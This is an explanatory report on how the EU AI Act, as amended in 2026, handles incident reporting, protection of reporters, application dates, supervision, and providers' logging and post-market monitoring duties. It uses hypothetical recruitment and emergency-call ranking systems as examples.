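# The EU AI Act and protected reporting of AI incidents

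## What is protected reporting, and why does the AI Act matter to it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended it in July 2026. The Act requires companies that develop certain AI systems to tell public authorities when those systems cause serious harm, and the authorities can respond with orders and fines.

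Protected reporting is another way of learning from failures. Someone who makes or notices an error reports it under rules that keep their identity confidential, limit how the report can be used against them, or both. Civil aviation relies on it heavily, and versions exist in medicine and on the railways. The reports often describe near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for a company that sells software for sorting job applications. On Monday morning she finds that an update she released on Friday pushes applicants with a gap in their employment to the bottom of the list. No customer ran the software over the weekend, so no applicant lost anything, and she restores the old version in ten minutes. She knows it happened because she skipped a four-hour test, as her colleagues routinely do. If she writes this down, the company can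 fix the test, but the note will also show that she broke a rule, which nobody would otherwise discover.

### Who must report, who may know, and what may follow

Reporting is mandatory when a rule requires someone to report and voluntary when that person may choose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandates generally cover severe harm, while systems for near misses tend to be voluntary. Either kind of report can be protected. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on reporting safety events in civil aviation, sets up both mandatory and voluntary channels and protects the people who use either.

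A report is confidential when the recipient knows who sent it but keeps the name from others, and anonymous when only the sender knows. Nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, and Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable. Leaving out the name can also fail to hide who the reporter is. If only three people could have released a software update, for example, the details of an unsigned report about it can identify the engineer who wrote it. The European Union's aviation regulation has separate terms for this reason. "Disidentified" information lacks names, addresses and other personal data. "Anonymisation" also removes any other detail, including the name of the organisation, from which a reader could infer who was involved.

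Secrecy limits who may read a report, including both its contents and the name on it. A use restriction is a legal rule that information given for safety purposes may not serve as a ground for punishment or liability. People often conflate the two, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI incident reporting. A regulator can keep a report from the press and competitors and still fine the company based on it, and a report can be open to everyone while the law bars a disciplinary board from relying on it. The European Union put both kinds of rule into Article 15 of its aviation regulation. The first paragraph requires appropriate confidentiality, and the second forbids member states, organisations and the EU's aviation safety agency to use the information to attribute blame or liability.

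Use restrictions are usually narrower than they first appear. Under Article 16 of the same regulation, member states must refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches of the law that they learn of *only* because someone reported them. The breach itself gets no immunity, so an inspector who finds it independently may act on it. National criminal law still applies, and people who suffered damage keep any right to sue that national law gives them.

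These rules rest on the idea of a just culture. The European Union defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for acts, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Aviation staff, for instance, lose protection if they show "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk and other conditions are also met. The line is hard to apply. Before the engineer decides whether to write the note, she has to guess whether somebody else will treat skipping a four-hour test that everybody skips as an ordinary lapse or as gross negligence.

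### Why protect the people who report errors?

The person closest to an error usually learns of it first and often has the most to lose by disclosing it. Automated monitoring reduces the need for people to report errors but doesn't remove it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Many of those were probably technical faults that harmed nobody. But a monitor would be likely to miss an error such as a wrong ranking that looks normal.

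Wei and Heim found in the literature that a primary reason people do not report is fear of being identified and of the reprisals or damage to reputation that might follow. This fear persists even in anonymous systems. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) draws on interviews with fifteen laboratory workers and five aviation workers. The laboratory workers, who have no legal just-culture rule comparable to the one in commercial aviation, were extremely reluctant to report incidents. The sample is very small, and laboratories differ from airlines in many ways besides the law, so the study is better evidence that the reluctance exists than that legislation would remove it.

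Near misses share causes with accidents and are far more common, so when people don't report them, organisations lose evidence that could help prevent accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions. If they roughly do, an organisation that studies only its disasters discards most of its evidence and learns nothing until someone gets hurt. The European Union gave much the same reason for its aviation rules, saying that safety-related incidents and deficiencies often come before accidents and reveal the hazards.

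The European Commission, the EU's executive body, reviewed the aviation regulation five years after it entered into force. It credited the regulation with increasing the number, completeness and quality of reports, but also found difficulties in applying the just-culture provisions. The regulation imposed reporting duties as well as protections, so the increase in reports can't be attributed to protection alone.

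### What victims and regulators need

Suppose one customer did run the software on Saturday, and forty applicants lost an interview. None of them can see the ranking. The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives affected people a right to complain to an authority, but that right is little use to someone who doesn't know anything went wrong. The authority needs the facts too, because other employers may be about to use the same version. A scheme that protected the engineer by keeping her note from all of these people would harm them.

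There is also evidence that having to report to regulators changes what companies do. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Some of the laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Similarly, when the US road-safety regulator left its disclosure requirements vague, car makers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the faults under investigation.

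But this evidence is about companies, while most of the evidence for protection is about individual employees. The arguments for protection and accountability conflict less often than the debate suggests. The argument for protection looks strongest when someone discloses an honest mistake that hurt nobody, and Wei and Heim report a consensus in the literature that self-reporting of near misses should not be punished. The argument for accountability is strongest when a company's product has injured people. The difficult cases are between these, above all when an employee's candid account is also the best evidence against the employer.

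Wei and Heim found that reporting systems built for both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator will not attract many reports if the regulator can fine those who use it. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. American aviation uses this approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish an airline.

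### The AI Act in outline

The Act works like the EU's laws on the safety of products. A manufacturer must meet certain requirements before selling the product and must follow its performance afterwards, and public authorities can intervene if it proves dangerous. How much the Act demands depends on the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases.
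- **High risk.** These systems carry the fullest duties. A system falls into this class either as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a tool for robot-assisted surgery (Annex I of the Act), or because it has a listed sensitive use, such as credit scoring or the sorting of job applications (Annex III).
- **Limited or transparency risk.** Chatbots, for example, must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.
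- **Minimal risk.** The Act imposes no obligations specific to these systems. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, the estimate was that they would make up 85% of the total.

The engineer's software is therefore probably high-risk. Her employer is what the Act calls a provider, meaning anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that uses the software to choose staff is a deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* includes both definitions in its annotated text. A market surveillance authority is the national body that supervises AI systems on the market in its country and can order corrections or impose penalties.

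The Act treats general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. A model is a component that becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out further duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could spread through the many products built on them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models.

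Reports of harm follow two routes. Article 73 (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 73* page) requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, earlier than the main duties for high-risk systems.

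### One authority for reports and penalties

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reports under Article 73 should both warn authorities early of harmful patterns and establish clear accountability for providers. Wei and Heim found this combination to be rare.

Under the Act, the same bodies receive incident reports and penalise breaches. When a market surveillance authority receives a report under Article 73, it must take appropriate measures within seven days, while the provider investigates the incident and cooperates with the authority. The report may show that the provider neglected its duties, and the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. The same maximum applies to providers of general-purpose models.

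The 2026 amendment extended this arrangement to the AI Office, which now has exclusive competence over certain AI systems, including many that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. Providers of the high-risk systems in that group report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the new *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority when it supervises these systems.

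Article 55 requires authorities to keep what they receive under it confidential, including trade secrets, but neither Article 55 nor Article 73 contains a use restriction like the one in aviation law. EU aviation law also defines a reporter as a human being, whereas under these two articles the reporter is the provider, normally a company. Information about an error therefore has to pass from an employee to the company and then to the authority, and either the employee or the company can withhold it out of fear.

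Some writers want to change this. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays an argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should follow aviation by separating AI incident reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contains a milder proposal to give companies that disclose near misses protection from liability, or regulatory credit for good faith. Wei and Heim doubt that the American aviation model would transfer easily. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data. Labour unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. A close partnership between regulator and companies could also end with the companies steering the regulator.

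For now, a provider that discloses a serious incident does so to a body that can punish the provider for it. It is unclear whether the Act still leaves room for confidential learning. If it does, most of that room should be for events like the engineer's, because the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened and, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, does not include near misses. Her company has no duty under Article 73 to report the bad update, and that article gives her no protection if she writes it down.

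## Which of the Act's duties apply now, and to whom?

In December 2026, providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents under the AI Act, but providers of high-risk systems probably don't. If forty applicants had lost an interview this week because of the engineer's update, her company would most likely have had no duty to report it under Article 73, even if the harm counted as a serious incident.

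### The timetable after the amendment

The European Union postponed the main high-risk rules in July 2026 because the technical standards that help companies comply were late, as were many of the national authorities. The European Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that enough support was available, with fixed dates only as a backstop, but several governments preferred fixed dates alone, and the final law uses those. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' remarks on a draft, Austria suggested starting the requirements on time and delaying only the penalties, so that authorities could give guidance or ask for corrections in the meantime. Lawmakers chose to delay the requirements, but the Austrian option would have given companies a period in which to disclose problems with less fear of fines.

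The dates below come from the adopted text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For older general-purpose models and large EU databases, the dates come from the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including incident reporting under Article 55 |
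| 2 August 2026 | General application date. Transparency rules start, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose model duties for models launched before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applications |
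| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in the regulated products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act extends to older AI components of the large EU databases in Annex X |

Providers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for a breach. Models launched before August 2025 get extra time to comply, but this matters less each month because companies replace their models quickly. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, still includes this exemption.

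### Does Article 73 bind anyone yet?

Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 72 covers post-market monitoring (the provider's continuing review of how a system performs after release), and Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. Both are in Chapter IX. The new dates for high-risk systems cover only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and the amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, does not postpone Chapter IX.

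But both articles address providers of "high-risk AI systems", and lawmakers postponed the part of Chapter III containing Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The two articles therefore take effect before Article 6 does.

The closest thing to an official answer is in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides the Commission presented to governments in December 2025. The Commission said that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. In its view, duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act "may already apply" but have no practical effect, because nobody is subject to them. Its example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The Commission did not mention Articles 72 or 73, but the same reasoning covers them.

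These slides are weak authority because they explained a proposal seven months before the final text, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the proposal postponed the same three sections as the final text, so the argument still applies. The Commission's later timeline is also consistent with it. The timeline lists the rules that authorities have enforced since August 2026 (on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy), and reporting by providers of high-risk systems is not among them. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, published before the amendment, gave August 2026 as the expected start date for the Article 73 rules.

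Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a public tracker of digital regulation, contradicts this. It states that Articles 72 and 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk systems under Section A of Annex I. Section A lists the product laws that operate alongside the full AI Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. For the product laws in Section B, such as those on aircraft and cars, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly.

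According to the tracker, the amendment brings this duty forward, probably because of how Article 113 was originally worded. The original text delayed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. Article 6(1) is the rule that classifies AI in regulated products, and the "corresponding obligations" presumably included monitoring and reporting. The amended text drops that phrase and lists three sections of one chapter instead. Read literally, the change delays the design requirements for AI in a lift by a year, while the duty to report its failures applies a year earlier.

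This reading has some merit. Article 6 has been part of the law since 2024, and a company can use it and the annexes to find out whether its product will be high-risk. Lawmakers also knew they could postpone other chapters, since Italy had suggested adding Chapter VI, on support for innovation, to the delay. Chapter VI's rules on testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions would also have nothing to apply to if no system counted as high-risk before December 2027.

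It would be odd, though, if an amendment meant to give companies more time required some of them to report a year earlier than before. The tracker's reading is also hard to limit to regulated products. If Article 73 can bind a lift maker before Article 6 applies, it can also bind a seller of recruitment software, because the general application date is the same for both. The lawmakers' schedule also counts against the tracker's reading, since the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which makes sense if providers need the plans from December 2027.

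The Commission's reading is therefore better, though the drafting leaves room for argument. Even if the tracker were right, makers of medical devices would have to report only incidents that involve breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, under Article 73(10) (reproduced on rgpd.com).

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts older systems, which also counts against the tracker's view. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant part of Chapter III applies, the Act covers that system only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption is from "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, so it also covers the duties in Articles 72 and 73. The bans on prohibited practices still apply to older systems.

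The exemption in Article 111(2) seems to cover every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. Only changes made after December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, could end it. So even a lift maker that can already tell its system is high-risk appears to be exempt from reporting for now.

This argument has two difficulties. First, the exemption depends on "the date of application of Chapter III", but that chapter's five sections don't all start to apply on the same date. Second, the Commission's FAQ page still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, which would leave newer systems outside the exemption. But that date does not appear in the amended Article 111(2), and the same FAQ answer wrongly gives the end of 2030, instead of 2 August 2030, as the deadline for systems used by public authorities. The recital that explains the exemption refers to systems launched before the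 "relevant provisions" apply, which fits the new high-risk dates better.

The exemption is also very broad if read literally. An older high-risk chatbot would not have to tell people that it is a machine, while an ordinary chatbot would. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted that, and a court might narrow the exemption to avoid it.

The exemption will matter long after 2027 because it covers a type and model of system, not each copy. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Spain objected during the negotiations that this would leave such systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", as the Council of the EU recorded, and proposed that all of them comply by 2 August 2030. The final law sets that deadline only for systems intended for use by public authorities,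 so a recruitment tool sold only to private employers may never have to comply.

Whether an older system stays exempt therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by comparison with the provider's initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Older systems may never have had this assessment, so the comparison is awkward. The engineer's faulty Friday update would not end the exemption in 2026, because changes before the cut-off don't count. In 2028, a routine bug fix would probably not end it either, but a redesign of how the software ranks people probably would. The rule gives providers a reason to avoid large changes, including some that would make their systems safer.

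### Machinery

The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. A company that makes a factory robot with an AI safety component will therefore not report the robot's failures under Article 73 itself.

Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers lawmakers have given it. These rules have to reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. It is uncertain how closely they will follow Article 73, because they will go into an annex on health and safety requirements for machines, and a duty to report an accident within a certain number of days is a different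 sort of rule from a requirement about how to build a robot.

Lawmakers chose the 2028 date "to avoid a legal gap" and to match the start of the relevant high-risk rules. This is further evidence that Article 73 does not yet bind makers of regulated products. If it did, moving machinery to Section B would have opened a gap of up to two years in the reporting of machine failures.

Parts of the AI Act may also be limited for products covered by other laws in Section A, but this should not affect reporting. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in those cases, but not Articles 72 and 73. In a statement for the minutes of the Council of the EU, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this deadline.

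### Who supervises whom

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but under the amended Article 75 the AI Office has exclusive authority over two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

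National authorities keep some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- systems related to the regulated products in Annex I
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

These exceptions do not apply to the rule on very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

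The AI Office has authority over providers, but over deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. One product can therefore have two supervisors. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model and sells the tool to a bank, the Office supervises the company and a national authority supervises the bank's use of the tool. If the national authority suspects the company has broken the law, it can ask the Office to look into the matter, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

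Under Article 75(1a), reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems in these two groups go to the Office, and most of the rules in Article 73 apply to them. The Office must then promptly send the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Ordinarily, the report goes to the authority of the country where the incident happened. If a tool harmed applicants in Portugal and its provider's representative was in Ireland, the Office would have to inform the Irish authority. The new paragraph does not expressly require the Office to inform the Portuguese authority, although general duties of cooperation might lead it to do so.

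This route concerns high-risk systems, so on the Commission's reading there will be no reports to send through it before December 2027 either. By then the Office will need staff to handle them. In its slides for the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that its proposed version of the new supervisory role would require 53 additional full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed from other work, compared with 117 if national authorities kept the task. The Commission also considers the Office exempt from the independence requirements for national authorities, because it has their powers but is not formally one of them.

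If the engineer's company built its ranking tool on a model bought from an unrelated developer, it will send any future report to a national authority. If its parent company developed the model, the report will go to the AI Office in Brussels.

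## What must providers and deployers record about how a system behaves?

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to record far more than it reports. It must list its system's risks before release, build the system to keep logs, collect evidence of how the system performs in use, and revise the list of risks when that evidence changes. Most of these records stay inside the company unless an authority asks for them, and many concern errors that harmed nobody.

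In an invented example, a company releases software in March 2028 that ranks emergency calls. The software transcribes each call as it happens and suggests a priority from 1 (send an ambulance immediately) to 4 (the caller can wait). An ambulance service's dispatch centre uses the software for all 1,000 calls it takes each day. Call handlers see the suggestion and can change it. Annex III lists the ranking of emergency calls as a sensitive use, so the software is high-risk. It was released too late for the exemption for older systems. The company is the provider and the dispatch centre is the deployer.

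### Listing the risks before release

Article 9 requires a risk management system, which is a documented process and not a piece of software. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The process has four steps, which the provider has to repeat for as long as the system exists:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
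2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that show up in monitoring data after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

In the first step, the company might write that the software could rank a cardiac arrest as priority 3 because the caller sounds calm. In the second, it estimates from tests how often this would happen and notes that a patient could die. It also considers misuse, such as handlers who accept every suggestion without thinking when the centre is busy. For the fourth step, the Act directs the provider to first remove or reduce a risk through design, then control what it cannot remove, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall.

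The provider must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. The Act doesn't specify numbers for these thresholds. The company might decide, for example, that the software may rank no more than 2.5% of calls lower than an experienced nurse would.

Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The risk file therefore does not cover a shortage of ambulances, even if a wrong ranking leads to a death only because of that shortage.

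For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider itself checks that these documents and the system meet the requirements, and no outside body has to review them before the software goes on sale. The first outsider to read the risk file may be an authority that asks for it after something has gone wrong.

### What the logs contain and how long they last

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify when a system may become dangerous or may have changed substantially, and should help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified a match. For all other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are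 relevant.

The call-ranking company might log the time of each call, the software version, the suggested priority and the priority the handler chose. It could use these logs to count how often handlers disagree with the software, but to find out why, somebody has to listen to the call recordings, which the dispatch centre holds.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical and quality management documentation for ten years after the system's release. In the example, the company must keep its test reports until March 2038, but it could delete the April 2028 logs in October 2028 if six months suits an emergency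 service. That is doubtful, because a bereaved family may take longer than six months to complain.

The Act is less clear about how long providers must keep the results of monitoring. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the monitoring plan and a description of how the provider evaluates performance after release, but it does not mention the findings. These may count as documentation of the quality management system, because that system includes carrying out the monitoring. A cautious provider will therefore keep them for ten years, but a provider that fears lawsuits could argue that it may delete them sooner.

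### Monitoring the system in use

Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on a system's performance, so they can't just wait for complaints. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The work required depends on the technology and its risks.

The article doesn't mention near misses. But the Act defines post-market monitoring as reviewing experience from use to identify any need for corrective *or preventive* action. A provider will struggle to prevent harm if it studies only cases where harm occurred. If the software ranks a stroke as priority 4 and the handler corrects it, that near miss is relevant data on performance.

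Much of this data starts with the deployer. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. The instructions therefore affect what the provider learns. If the company uses them to ask the dispatch centre for a monthly count of changed rankings, it will probably get one, but the centre may never carry out an audit if the instructions don't mention it. Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, so a careful company will also put the details in its contract.

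The table uses invented numbers to show what the two organisations might collect in April 2028. "Monitoring records" here means whatever files the provider uses to document its monitoring under Article 72.

| Signal | Number in April | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Calls ranked by the software | 30,000 | Automatic logs |
| Rankings that handlers changed | 1,500, of which 900 to a more urgent level | Automatic logs, then a monthly count in the monitoring records |
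| Cardiac arrests and strokes ranked 3 or 4 until a handler corrected them | 12 | The centre's error reports, then the monitoring records |
| Calls the software could not transcribe | 45 | Automatic logs, then the monitoring records and a fault report to the supplier of the speech recognition |
| Calls ranked too low, in a sample that a nurse listened to again | 6 of 300, including 2 that the handler also missed | The centre's audit file, then the monitoring records |
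| Complaints from callers and ambulance crews | 14 | The centre's complaints file, then the monitoring records |

Suppose that nobody came to serious harm, and that the two patients whose calls both the software and the handler ranked too low waited too long but recovered. Those two calls are still the most worrying entry in the table. Two in 300 suggests about 200 such calls a month, although the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 to 700. The centre could not have found the two calls from the logs alone, because the handler agreed with the software. It found them only because a nurse listened again and wrote down what she heard.

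The company buys its speech recognition from another firm, so it also depends on that firm for information about the 45 failed transcriptions. Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

The duties to monitor and inform do not cover police forces' "sensitive operational data", which means data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. If a police control room used the same software, it could withhold the recording of a call about a kidnapping it was still investigating. It would still have to monitor the software and pass on what it could, because the exception covers only this data. The ambulance service in the example cannot use the exception because it is not a law enforcement authority.

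### From a pattern to a correction

An analyst at the company reads the reports on the 12 corrected cardiac arrests and strokes and notices that seven of the callers spoke the local language as a second language. Seven cases are too few to prove much, so in May nurses listen again to 500 calls from second-language speakers and 500 from everyone else. They find that the software ranked 30 calls in the first group (6%) and 8 in the second (1.6%) too low. Only about a tenth of all callers are second-language speakers, so the overall error rate is still about 2%, which is within the company's limit of 2.5%.

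Under the third step of Article 9, the company now has to evaluate this finding as a new risk in its risk file. The fourth step requires measures only against risks identified in the first step, not those that emerge from monitoring. This drafting gap probably has little effect, because a risk revealed by monitoring becomes a known risk, and the provider has to include known risks when it next reviews the file.

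The company may want to check whether the errors also vary with ethnic origin, which is a specially protected kind of personal data. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended that permission, under strict conditions, to deployers such as the dispatch centre. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. The company's conclusions could therefore stay on file long after the data supporting them has been deleted.

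Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action if it considers, *or has reason to consider*, that its system does not comply with the Act. A provider therefore can't avoid the duty by ignoring evidence that its system doesn't comply. It must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Here, the company might switch to better speech recognition and warn every dispatch centre that uses the product. It must also describe relevant changes, such as the new speech recognition, in the technical documentation.

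Providers will have to report some of these errors to an authority even though nobody was harmed. A provider that becomes aware that its system "presents a risk" must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Article 79(1) takes the meaning of this phrase from the EU's general law on product supervision, where it is roughly a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. It is uncertain whether a system that complies with the Act can trigger this duty, because the provider's notice has to describe "the nature of the non-compliance". But a serious near miss could clearly trigger it if the system also failed to meet a requirement, for example on accuracy.

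The deployer's duty applies even if the system complies with the Act. If the dispatch centre has reason to consider that using the software as instructed may create such a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, and the deadlines in Article 73 apply.

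If a dispatch centre suspends the software, handlers will have to rank calls without help, and if they make more mistakes than the software does, more patients will be in danger. Article 26(5) has no exception for this case. The centre could argue that a system safer than the alternative does not present an unacceptable risk, but this argument is weaker for second-language callers, whom an unaided handler might serve better. The duty also gives the centre a reason not to write down its suspicions, because a memo saying that the software may be dangerous is good evidence that the centre had to inform the authority and turn off a tool it depends on.

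### The monitoring plan after the amendment

A provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements that plans had to include. The amendment removed this requirement, as the old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* page shows. The Commission must now publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start. A recital in the amendment describes the template as voluntary.

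According to that recital, common binding rules should exist only where strictly necessary, and providers should be able to design monitoring that suits their organisation. This is reasonable, since a company that ranks emergency calls and one that scores exam papers have different errors to look for. But providers' results will be harder to compare. One provider of call-ranking software might count every ranking a handler corrected, while a competitor counts only complaints. An authority reading both files could easily conclude that the more careful company has the worse product. A binding list could have made every plan cover near misses, although nobody knows whether the Commission would have included them.

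The amendment also seems to have left an inconsistency in the Act. Providers of products such as medical devices, which often have monitoring plans under other laws, may add the Act's elements to those plans "using the template". Read literally, this makes the template compulsory for them and optional for everyone else. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that, and the guidance could clarify it.

### The quality management system and the standards

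Article 17 requires providers to cover all of this in a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions. It lists 13 elements, including the risk management system, post-market monitoring, procedures for reporting serious incidents, record-keeping, and an "accountability framework" setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Smaller companies can implement the system on a smaller scale. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of the requirements by following their existing governance rules, but not those on risk management, post-market monitoring or incident reporting.

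The articles leave many practical questions open, such as how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards meant to answer some of them, at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't follow them must show compliance in another way.

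The Commission has so far approved only one of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links especially to Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect under the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) notes that the two bodies missed deadlines for the whole set in April and August 2025, and that the other standards were still in development in October 2026.

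Providers are therefore waiting for the standards on the first two parts of the cycle. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The draft on logging reached the same stage on 28 May and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, according to the entry for iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would take effect around the end of August 2027, about three months before companies have to comply. Companies will need to decide well before then what their systems log, because adding logs to finished software is expensive.

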